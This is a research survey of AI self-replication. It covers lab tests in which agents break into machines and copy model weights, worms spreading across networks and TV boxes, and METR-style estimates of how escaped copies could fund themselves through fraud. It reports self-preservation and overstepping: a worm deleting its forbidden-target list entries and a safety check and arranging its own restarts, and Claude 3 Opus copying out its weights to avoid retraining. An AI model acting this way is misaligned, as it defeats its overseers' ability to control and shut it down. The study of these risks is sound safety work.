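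In cybersecurity the gap is somewhat wider. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months, because GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index in October, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out.

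Benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. When Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those. In July, AISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on short security tasks but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI is less confident in the second result because it had fewer long tests, but a gap on long tasks would matter because an escaped model would need to do them well.

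Good weight security therefore keeps a given level of ability from the public for a few months, unless other developers stop publishing. It can keep a particular model contained for much longer, which matters if that model has learned to pursue goals its developer did not intend. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies use only internally, which may be further ahead. These should be the easiest to protect with egress limits, because very little data needs to leave the data centre when a model has no outside customers.

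## Have models copied themselves onto other computers in tests?

Since 2024, AI agents in laboratory tests have set up working copies of published models on other machines. At first they used machines they could already access, but by 2026 they had also done it on machines they had to break into. In nearly all of these tests the researchers told the agent to make the copy, and in all of them they provided the hardware.

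### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

METR, then called ARC Evals, first tested agents on the separate tasks involved in spreading to other computers. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks. The tasks, listed in the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), included creating a Bitcoin wallet, setting up the open-weight model GPT-J and making an agent restart automatically. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The researchers did not find this very reassuring, because they thought a model trained with the equivalent of 100 times as much compute might do far better, and that fine-tuning might improve even the existing models.

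A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked agents to do the whole copying job. Their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Llama produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. The "red line" refers to a rule many scientists have proposed, that no AI system should copy itself without human approval.

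Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the test to 32 models. The starting machine and the target were isolated environments on one physical server with eight A800s, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market. The target could use one of the eight. The agent received login details for a service that gave it access to the target. It then had to transfer its weights and harness, identify and install the missing software, and start the copy. A trial succeeded if the copy answered a greeting within two hours for the larger models or 40 minutes for the smaller ones.

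Eleven of the 32 models made at least one working copy of themselves in ten trials each. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion did best, succeeding seven times each. The Mistral model needs 246 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it could only have fitted on the target's single 80 GB chip in compressed form. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a good home computer, succeeded three times. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a broad benchmark, tended to copy themselves more often (correlation 0.69).

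Copying files to a machine that is already open to the agent proves little by itself, since ordinary software has done it for decades. The Fudan agents also didn't have to earn money or find a computer, whereas METR counted acquiring resources as part of the ability it was testing. The Fudan researchers replied, in effect, that even this much had surprised people. OpenAI and Google had reported that their models could do few of the tasks involved, and had blamed weak planning and problem-solving. Much weaker models succeeded in the Fudan tests, which Pan and colleagues attribute to a better harness. The agents did solve some problems along the way. For example, when the target had too little disk space, one agent deleted files already there.

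AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, covers much of what the Fudan studies left out, but tests each part separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running outside human control. The best of the seven models AISI tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when only the hardest versions counted. However, a model had ten tries at each task and had to succeed only once:

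chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per try)^10

A model that succeeded in only 7% of its tries would therefore score about 50%.

The models were good at renting servers through cloud companies' websites and at handling cryptocurrency, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They all failed a simple identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching document, although AISI expected better image generators to change this soon. They struggled to get weights past realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI argues that a model that fails some of these tasks probably cannot spread by itself, but does not claim that a model that passes them all could. A real attempt needs every step to work in sequence, so an agent with a 50% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

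### Breaking in and copying in the same run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade tested whether an AI agent could break into another machine and copy a model onto it. They ran more than 1,000 trials, most of them between two isolated environments on one server. The target ran a small web application in which the researchers had planted one security flaw. They gave the agent the target's address, standard tools and an instruction to take control of the target and set up a working copy of the model there. The agent had to find the flaw itself and decide how to move and install the model.

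The largest of the four Qwen models has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 GB, so it needed two H100s, which cost $5–8 an hour to rent. The three smaller ones each ran on a single A100 at $1–2 an hour. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of the largest Qwen model.

| Model | Refused the task | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0% | 100% | 6% |
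| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 14% | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6% | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 33% | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 56% | 94% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4% | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0% | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 58% | 33% |

The last two columns leave out the runs where the model refused. If refusals counted as failures, Opus 4.6 would fall to about 72%, Qwen3.6-27B to 27% and GPT-5.4 to 15%. The samples are also fairly small. Qwen3.6-27B made 16 working copies in 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 47%.

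The success rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 in nine months. The models improved mostly at ordinary system administration, such as transferring a very large file, installing software that suits the machine's accelerators and finding out why a program will not start. Better hacking did not contribute, because Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It usually failed after that, and got the weights onto the target only eight times. GPT-5 moved the weights in 20 runs but never managed to start the runtime. Opus 4.5 started it in 26 runs, but the new copy answered in only six. Even if nobody wants models to get better at setting up copies, they probably will, because developers train them hard on system administration, which customers pay for.

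Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both reached 33%. Air and colleagues conclude that the small open-weight model already matches GPT-5.4, but the comparison is unfair. Qwen had to copy its own weights, at most 54 GB, onto one accelerator, while GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than twice that size on two accelerators. The Qwen agent could also hand the copying to a second agent that started with a fresh prompt, whereas GPT-5.4 did everything in one long session. These differences matter because many of the failed runs ended when the agent ran out of room for text or a transfer took too long.

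The open-weight results also date from May. In October, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

### A chain of copies

A copy is more worrying if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues first tested this by saving the state of a machine after a successful copy and using that machine to attack a new target. The largest Qwen model made a working copy in 19% of its runs from the original machine, 9% from the first copy and 6% from the second. With one attempt at each stage, it would complete all three about one time in a thousand. An agent that kept trying would succeed much more often, as long as nobody noticed the failures.

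In a second version, the researchers used the four machines they had rented in different countries. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and left it alone. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached the machine in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. Moving 119 GB over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 16 minutes, and this model was smaller, so the agents probably spent most of the time on work other than copying files.

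This is one successful chain, and the researchers give no success rate for it. If each step had the same 33% chance of success that the model had against the first target, about one chain in 27 would get that far. The researchers had also configured every machine so that the same address led to the next target, so the agents never had to search for one.

### How easy were the targets?

Each target had a single, easily exploited flaw, and none had the defences that companies normally use to block or detect intruders. The applications also stored login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. Air and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Futurism reports that the security expert O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

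In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins also objected that a large language model is far harder to spread than a small worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He considered it infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself. Other experts in the article expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes would attract attention on a monitored network.

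This argument is convincing for an ordinary office, where hardly anyone sends a 119 GB file. It is less convincing for places that have accelerators, because companies that run AI models move files of this size all the time, and a new inference server looks much like their existing ones. Watkins's point about Mythos has also weakened since May, because anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good as Mythos at cybersecurity. But a copy of a model that large would still need something like an eight-accelerator server, and there are far fewer of those to break into than machines with one accelerator.

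### A worm that spread for a week

A month after Palisade's study, a group led from the University of Toronto published an experiment with many more targets in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). The group built a worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so computer owners can stop them by fixing the flaws they use. This worm examined each machine and devised its own attack. The researchers withheld many details so that criminals could not easily rebuild it.

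Researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB accelerator. In each of 15 runs, it started on one machine and operated for seven days without human help. On average, it found the planted flaw on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

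Only 44% of attempts ended in full control. The rest failed mostly because the model wrote faulty code after correctly identifying the flaw. But several copies were working at once, and each could try again where another had failed. The worm also used published information about flaws that had become known after its model was trained, and took control in 41 of 67 attempts against the three machines with such flaws. It needed about five days to reach half the machines, while older worms can cross a network in minutes.

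The worm was also designed to run its model on the machines it captured. A copy on a machine with an accelerator would start its own model and answer requests from copies on machines without one. Guan and colleagues describe this as reasoning on stolen computing power, with no single part whose loss would stop the worm. The 15 runs did not test this part of the design. The researchers had too few accelerators to run so many networks at once, so the five machines meant to have accelerators had none. Instead, a shared pool of 30 accelerators outside the network ran the model for every copy.

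The worm therefore copied only its harness in those runs. Each new copy sent its requests back through the earlier copies to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. Like API-dependent copies, the worm's copies relied on a remote model, and turning off the pool or the first machine would have disabled all of them.

The researchers tested the missing part separately, on machines with real accelerators. Given full access from the start, the worm set up a working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. Copying the harness alone worked in 30 of the 32. If 44% of attacks gave the worm control and 69% of those led to a copy with its own model, about 30% of attempts would succeed. That is close to Palisade's best result for an open-weight model, but the estimate assumes that machines with accelerators are as easy to break into as the others.

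Even the harness needed help to copy itself. Early versions of the agent kept making mistakes when they installed software on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers wrote tools to package the worm and start it. With those tools, the worm started a copy of itself on 88% of the machines it controlled. The network also made spreading easier, because every machine had at least one security flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran software to detect intruders.

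The researchers left one run out of their results because they had accidentally bundled the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found them and spread very quickly. After 80 hours the team tried to stop every copy by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again.

### What the researchers supplied

METR and AISI tested the parts of the process separately. In the other studies, agents were asked to make a complete copy, but the amount of work left to them varied.

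| Test | Finding the target | Getting in | Accelerators | Weights | Told to copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2025 | Supplied | Login details supplied | In the target | On the starting machine | Yes |
| Palisade | Address supplied | Agent broke in | In the target | On the starting machine | Yes |
| Toronto, 15 runs | Agent searched a small network | Agent broke in | In a pool outside the network | Not copied | Yes, by design |
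| Toronto, separate test | Supplied | Full access supplied | In the target | Available in the laboratory | Yes, by design |

No agent in these four tests had to search through many unsuitable machines to find one with a suitable accelerator. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding and breaking into suitable machines. Even on the Toronto network, five of the 33 machines were meant to have accelerators, a far higher share than on the internet. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence about whether scarce hardware would stop a model from spreading, but they do show that an agent that reaches suitable hardware has a fair chance of setting up a copy there.

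An agent could avoid the search by renting a server. RepliBench suggests that models were already good at using cloud companies' websites in 2025, but these tests did not require an agent to rent a machine and then copy itself there. The agents also did not have to get a closed model's weights out of its developer's data centre. Opus 4.6's 81% shows how well it can install an open-weight model, but it does not show whether Anthropic could keep Opus 4.6's own weights from getting out.

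### Ability and inclination

Palisade measured only whether models can copy themselves when told to, and a model that can may never do so otherwise. The refusal rates are also a poor guide to what models would do by themselves. The largest Qwen model refused in none of its 114 runs against one target and in 78% of its 421 runs in the next stage. Palisade attributes much of the difference to the target's name in the prompt. Changing the task's stated purpose also sometimes prevented a refusal.

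There is some evidence that models try to copy themselves without a direct instruction. The Fudan researchers showed an agent a notice that a new version would replace it and asked it to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another machine. But the request was close to an instruction to self-copy, and the notice gave the old system's "self-replication risk" as the reason for the upgrade, which may have suggested the idea.

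Air and colleagues cite stronger examples. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy out its own weights, the model did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control test. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running and given access to a group of servers. Researchers had built these artificial situations to bring out such behaviour. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, even though models' success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

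Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. When AISI introduced RepliBench, it suggested that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motivation, might have kept models from escaping. Air and colleagues think current models may have no lasting motive to spread, but they expect training on long tasks to encourage one, since an agent that stays running is more likely to finish its work.

The Toronto worm shows that an agent may override its restrictions and resist being stopped without any wish to survive. It had a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, and several times it removed its intended target from the list. When a safety check kept new copies from starting, it deleted the check. In two runs it arranged for its copies to restart if someone stopped them. Nobody had asked for any of this, but all of it helped with the task the researchers had set. The worm stayed inside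 the laboratory because the controls that confined it ran on a layer of the system it could not reach.

Whether a model is inclined to copy itself matters less if its weights are open, because a person can tell it to and fine-tune away its refusals. The experts in Live Science worried more about criminals doing this than about a model acting by itself. Criminals could also supply what the researchers did, such as a list of promising targets and a rented server to start from. A closed model would have to make the attempt against its developer's wishes, or with the help of someone who had stolen its weights.

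## Can a capable model run on cheap devices outside data centres?

The agents in the laboratory tests copied models to machines with accelerators, which few computers on the internet have. Television boxes, routers and other cheap household devices are far more common, and many have poor security. In October 2026 Anthropic showed that a group of them can run a fairly capable model, though extremely slowly. The models that have spread reliably from device to device are still much too large for this kind of hardware.

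### Splitting a model by layers

When a model is too big for one weak machine, several can share it, each holding a few complete layers. The first machine runs the newest token through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. The last machine produces the next token, which goes back to the first. Petals, a system released in 2022, lets volunteers combine their home computers this way over the internet. It ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards at about one token per second.

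The machines send each other very little data. The result of a layer is a list of a few thousand numbers, usually several kilobytes per token, which even a poor connection can carry. Delay is the bigger problem, because each token has to pass through every machine before work on the next one can start:

time per token = machines × (time to run one machine's layers + time to pass on the result)

*要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 差评, points out that each machine must wait for the one before it. If 15 machines are writing a single text, 14 are idle at any moment. Data centres avoid this by dividing every layer among the chips, which requires far faster links than the internet provides.

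The machines can produce more if they have several texts to work on, because the first machine can start on another text while the second handles the previous one. With 15 texts, all 15 machines could in theory stay busy and produce 15 times as much in total, but no single text would be finished any faster.

### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe three experiments at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. For one, they bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each, for about $55 apiece or $825 in total. They divided Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B among the boxes, two layers to each, according to a Chinese news report by 量子位, *Claude团队又搞事*. At 4 bits per parameter, each box would hold less than 1 GB of weights.

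The 15 boxes together generated 0.39 tokens per second, or one token every 2.6 seconds. Each box took about 0.17 seconds to do its share of the work and pass on the result. The boxes were all on one local network. If they had been in 15 different homes, with a delay of 30 milliseconds between each pair, each token would have taken about 0.45 seconds longer. Because the boxes are so slow, this would have reduced the speed only to 0.33 tokens per second.

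At 0.39 tokens per second, an agent would need three days to write the 100,000 tokens that a fairly long task might take. Stronger models would be much slower. At 4 bits for each of its 743 billion parameters, GLM-5.2 would take up about 372 GB, which would require at least 124 boxes with 3 GB free on each. It also uses almost ten times as many parameters per token as Gemma. If the time per token grew in proportion, GLM-5.2 would write one token every 25 seconds and need a month for the same task.

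A cheap device working alone can run only a very small model. Saxton's single-board computer, also with 4 GB of memory, ran the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 at about 13 tokens per second while still managing the house. The four-billion-parameter version would have needed about 3.6 GB, but the board had only 3 GB free.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

The researchers themselves installed Gemma on the TV boxes. In another experiment, they tested whether an agent could do this kind of work. The agent, which used the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, had to get another model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on nine types of hardware. These ranged from the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia board, to a Mac and a machine with an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card. The agent succeeded on eight.

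Zhou and Freeman divide self-replication into finding a target, gaining control of it, setting up inference and moving on to the next target. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) calls the third step the most underestimated. The agent has to choose software that suits the device, find versions that work together and deal with errors that may occur only on that machine. Ordinary malware follows fixed instructions and tends to fail on devices its author did not plan for. Older models in Palisade's tests also usually broke in easily but then failed at installation.

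One success on each of eight types of hardware does not show that the agent is reliable. In a related test, Qwen's first installation attempts succeeded about 45% of the time. Each new instance then started with the code, software and short notes left by the previous one. Over six generations the success rate rose to between 61% and 84%, although the model's weights never changed. Letting Qwen consult the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference. According to 爱范儿, the small model often could not identify what to ask.

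Copies of a spreading model could probably benefit from such notes too, since a type of device on which one copy failed would be easier for the next. But on a TV box, each failed attempt might waste a day or more. Several of the devices in this experiment were also far more powerful than a TV box, and Llama could run on a single machine without being split.

### Spreading through an emulated network

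For the remaining experiment, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, put a worm on one and told it to spread. The agent controlling the worm had to find the other devices, transfer the files, get Llama 3.1 8B working and start a new copy of the worm. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Nolan reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed every step. The smaller models could do individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

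The agent did not have to break in, because each device had a debugging service, normally meant for software developers, that accepted commands over the network without a password. The researchers deliberately left it open and described the results as an upper bound, according to Saxton.

GLM-5.2 could not have run on devices like these, so the agent must have relied on a copy running on larger hardware elsewhere. The worm resembled an API-dependent copy in that respect. If someone had switched off GLM-5.2, the devices would still have had Llama, an older and much weaker model that probably could not have kept the worm spreading.

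| Experiment | Hardware | Who installed the model | Model installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV boxes | 15 real boxes working as one group | The researchers | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Installation | Nine types of hardware | An agent using Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Worked on eight types |
| Spreading | Eight cloud computers imitating Android devices | An agent using GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

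No agent in these experiments installed the model it was running on or had to split a model among several devices. A 26-billion-parameter model would have to be split this way to spread across TV boxes.

### What two million devices would add up to

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet had more than two million, mostly cheap Android TV boxes and routers. Zhou and Freeman used it to estimate how much computing power an AI worm might gather if it spread as widely. With 15 devices to a group:

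2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 groups

133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens per second

量子位 instead gives 80,000 tokens per second and equates this with about 40 H100s. That would mean 0.6 tokens per second for each group, 50% more than the boxes achieved. The article does not explain the difference. The researchers may have assumed that a group could work on more than one text at a time.

Either figure is tiny for two million devices. At $2 an hour each, 40 H100s would cost $80 an hour to rent. That comparison probably overstates the botnet's capacity, because it assumes each H100 produces 2,000 tokens per second, and a chip serving many users should produce more with a model that uses only four billion parameters at a time. A good laptop can run the same Gemma model at up to 50 tokens per second, so about a thousand laptops might match the whole botnet. If every group could keep all its boxes busy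 by working on 15 texts at once, the botnet would match perhaps 400 H100s, which would rent for $800 an hour.

A criminal who only wanted to run a model would therefore do better to rent a few servers. Household devices would be more attractive to a person or model that expected to be cut off by cloud companies. Zhou and Freeman warn that such a worm would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. Its computing power would be spread over homes in many countries, and the owners would have little reason to suspect their TV boxes.

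Each of the 133,000 copies could write about 34,000 tokens a day, or 25,000 words. That would be enough for slow work that divides into independent pieces, such as sending personal-looking messages to thousands of people. A copy could correspond by email but not hold a phone conversation, because a 100-word reply would take nearly six minutes. More copies would not help with a task in which each step depends on the one before, and every copy would be only as capable as Gemma.

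The botnet would be far too slow to train a frontier model. Its output of 52,000 tokens per second with Gemma takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly as many as one accelerator performs in Marin's training run. Even if every box ran constantly, the botnet would need about 14 years to match that run's total computation, not counting the time spent exchanging data.

Growth would also be slow. The researchers combined the measured speed of the TV boxes with the amount of work an installation takes, and estimated that setting up inference on a new device would take Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours and Gemma 71 to 150 hours, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). Growing from one group to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings. At Gemma's speed, that would take seven to fifteen weeks if every installation worked and every group could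 always find 15 more boxes.

The groups would also be fragile. Unplugging one box would hardly affect the botnet as a whole, as 量子位 suggests, but it would disrupt the group that box belonged to. If each box had a 5% chance per day of losing its power or connection, all 15 would stay online for a full day only 46% of the time. Software can switch to another machine that has a copy of the missing layers, but keeping boxes as spares leaves fewer for new groups.

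### Small enough and good enough

To spread across household devices, a model must be small enough to run on them and capable enough to install itself on others. 爱范儿 puts the size limit at about 30 billion parameters, even when several devices share the model. In the October tests, models below that limit could not reliably complete the whole process. GLM-5.2 could, but it was about 25 times the size limit.

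Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Small open-weight models have gained about 13.7 points a year on this index. At that rate they would gain about three points between mid-October, when the study was published, and the end of December, so to catch up by then they must already have been within about three points of GLM-5.2.

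If the scores were that close, the index probably doesn't measure some of the skills replication requires. A small model can do well on many short tests and still fail when it has to complete dozens of steps in the right order, as the smaller models did on the emulated network. AISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on long simulated attacks than on short security tasks. Small models may therefore match GLM-5.2's score by the end of the year but take longer to match its success at spreading.

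Palisade's results from May make the forecast more plausible. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke into an easy target and set up a working copy of itself in 13% of its runs. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up about 18 GB, which could fit on 15 TV boxes, and it uses only about three billion parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of its runs, but it uses all its parameters for every token. On the boxes, it would probably take about 17 seconds per token, or 20 days for a 100,000-token task.

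Both models ran on accelerators in those tests. It is uncertain whether they could repeat those results on TV boxes, where they would also have to split themselves across several devices and each attempt would take days.

Better home computers would remove much of this difficulty. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single top gaming card, the RTX 5090 (32 GB of memory, which cost less than $2,500), performed as well as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. If the estimate still holds, a model comparable to Claude Mythos 5, released around June 2026, should first run on such a card between December 2026 and June 2027.

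Few homes have a computer that powerful. In October 2025 the newsletter Import AI (2025) described prototype malware that used a language model on the victim's own computer. It worked with some help from its author, but the only suitable computers were the author's gaming desktop and new PCs with special AI chips. More people will own suitable computers as they replace old ones, and software that runs AI models locally gives them a reason to buy more memory. A few thousand gaming computers would be more useful to an escaped model than two million TV boxes, because each gaming computer could hold the whole model and run it quickly.

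### How convincing is the warning?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusions. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI agents, that the researchers had told the agents to spread, and that the targets needed no password. Nolan quotes his view that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline claimed.

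Kurtzer is right that nobody in the study demonstrated a model spreading itself across household devices. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this too, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The missing passwords are a weaker objection, since badly secured TV boxes can clearly be broken into. Kimwolf's operators took over more than two million devices without needing a language model. The instruction to spread matters mainly if the concern is a model that spreads against everyone's wishes, and the experiments provide no evidence about that.

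The installation test is the strongest part of the study because it used real and varied hardware. The greatest uncertainty is whether an agent could combine the parts. It would have to take over a group of boxes, divide a model among them, keep the group online and then use it to capture the next group, all while writing one token every few seconds. A mistake that sets a fast agent back a minute could set this one back most of a day.

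### Stopping the spread

Defenders do not have to remove every copy of a worm. As with a disease, they only have to ensure that each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average before it disappears. That number is roughly:

new copies per copy = average lifetime ÷ time per attempt × success rate

A group running Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours for each attempt. If every attempt worked, defenders would have to remove the average group within three to six days. If half the attempts worked, defenders would have about twice as long.

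Internet providers could help by restricting infected customers' connections until they clean their devices. 爱范儿 cites research in which restricting connections and notifying customers removed 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% without notification. A group that survived the full 14 days would have time for two to four complete attempts, so cleaning would have to be faster or other defences would have to make more attempts fail. It would help that removing one box from a group can stop the other fourteen.

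The transfer of the weights is probably the easiest thing to notice. Each new group running Gemma needs about 13 GB of weights, which take about half an hour to send from one home at 60 megabits per second. A TV box normally receives video and rarely sends gigabytes. As Zhou and Freeman note, a worm could also download its weights again from a public site. To an internet provider, that would look more like ordinary video traffic, but the site's owner could notice large numbers of household devices requesting the same file.

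Once a group was running, its traffic would be much harder to spot by volume, because each box would send only several kilobytes every two or three seconds. Providers would instead have to look for TV boxes that constantly exchange messages with other TV boxes. Red Code also suggests looking for unauthorised software and long-running AI workloads on household devices, and setting up decoy devices that capture whatever attacks them.

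More secure devices would prevent many infections. Britain and some other countries have banned default passwords on internet-connected products, and owners can switch off debugging access they do not use. These measures also protect against ordinary botnets, so they are worthwhile even if the forecast about small models is wrong. But they will take years to have their full effect, because people keep using old TV boxes that manufacturers no longer fix or never fixed.

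## How many copies could an escaped model keep running?

An escaped model that rents its hardware can keep only as many copies running as it can pay for. A rented server runs a model far better than a thousand television boxes do, but the rent is due every month. The researchers paid for the hardware in all the replication tests, so none of the tests required a model to pay for its own.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, is the best-known analysis of how far such a model could spread. It concerns AI agents that no person or organisation controls. In its scenario, a capable model leaves its developer's control, and its copies earn or steal money, spend it on accelerators, avoid being shut down by the authorities, and multiply until they can do serious damage. METR found no step at which this would almost certainly fail before the population reached thousands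 or millions of human-equivalents, meaning enough copies to do the work of that many people.

METR's example of how agents could make money is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay money into the wrong account. METR calculated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought agents could get hardware by using shell companies to pass basic customer checks, or by buying gaming graphics cards, which it estimated made up about a tenth of the world's computing power for inference. It also thought competent agents could hide most of their clusters.

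METR presented this as an argument that growth is possible, not as a forecast. A population of copies can fail to grow without meeting any decisive barrier if the copies cost slightly more to run than they earn.

### When a copy pays for itself

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, reduces the problem to one comparison. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, can the model running on it keep earning $1 an hour without human help? If it can, the surplus pays for more copies, which earn a surplus of their own, and the numbers grow exponentially until something limits them. A simple version of this is:

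new copies per month = copies × (monthly income per copy − monthly rent per copy) ÷ cost of starting a copy

Suppose a copy occupies two H100s, enough for the largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests. Renting them for $5 an hour comes to $3,650 a month. If each copy earns 20% more than its rent, and starting another copy requires one month's rent in advance, then every five copies can pay for a sixth each month. The population would then double in just under four months, but growing from one copy to 4,000 would take nearly four years. If each copy earned twice its rent, the population would double every month and reach 4,000 in a year. A copy that earned 10% less than its rent could not multiply, and one month's rent in savings would keep it going for ten months.

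Shutdowns slow growth further. If providers closed a tenth of the accounts each month, the population with the 20% surplus would grow by about 10% a month and take more than seven years to reach 4,000 copies. If they closed more than a fifth each month, it would shrink.

Growth also stops when the copies run out of customers or victims. A thousand copies cannot each defraud the same company, so income per copy falls as the population grows, until it only just covers the rent. That sets a ceiling:

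largest number of copies = total yearly income ÷ yearly rent per copy

Renting two H100s costs about $44,000 to $70,000 a year, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. An income of $200 million a year, in line with METR's fraud example, would pay for roughly 2,900 to 4,600 pairs.

### Changing the assumptions

The maximum number of copies is proportional to income and inversely proportional to rent, so uncertainty about either makes the maximum uncertain too.

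| Hardware for one copy | Rent per hour | Copies on $20 million a year | Copies on $200 million | Copies on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 (Qwen3.6-27B) | $1 | 2,300 | 23,000 | 114,000 |
| One A100 (Qwen3.6-27B) | $2 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 57,000 |
| Two H100s (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | $4 | 570 | 5,700 | 29,000 |
| Two H100s (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | $5 | 460 | 4,600 | 23,000 |
| Two H100s (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | $8 | 290 | 2,900 | 14,000 |
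| Eight B300s (Kimi K3) | $64 | 36 | 360 | 1,800 |

The income is the least certain of these numbers. If 5% of the market is worth $200 million, the whole market is worth about $4 billion, and many human criminals already compete for it. The agents also wouldn't keep everything they stole, because banks freeze some transfers and money launderers take a share of the rest. If the agents kept half, they could afford only 1,400 to 2,300 pairs of H100s. All these figures also assume that the agents spend every dollar on rent.

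However, batching lets each copy run many instances. Qwen's weights leave about 40 GB free on two H100s. If that were enough for 20 instances, $200 million would support between 58,000 and 92,000 instances. Kimi K3, a frontier-size model, benefits even more. At 64 instances per server, 360 servers could run about 23,000 instances, at $1 an hour per instance.

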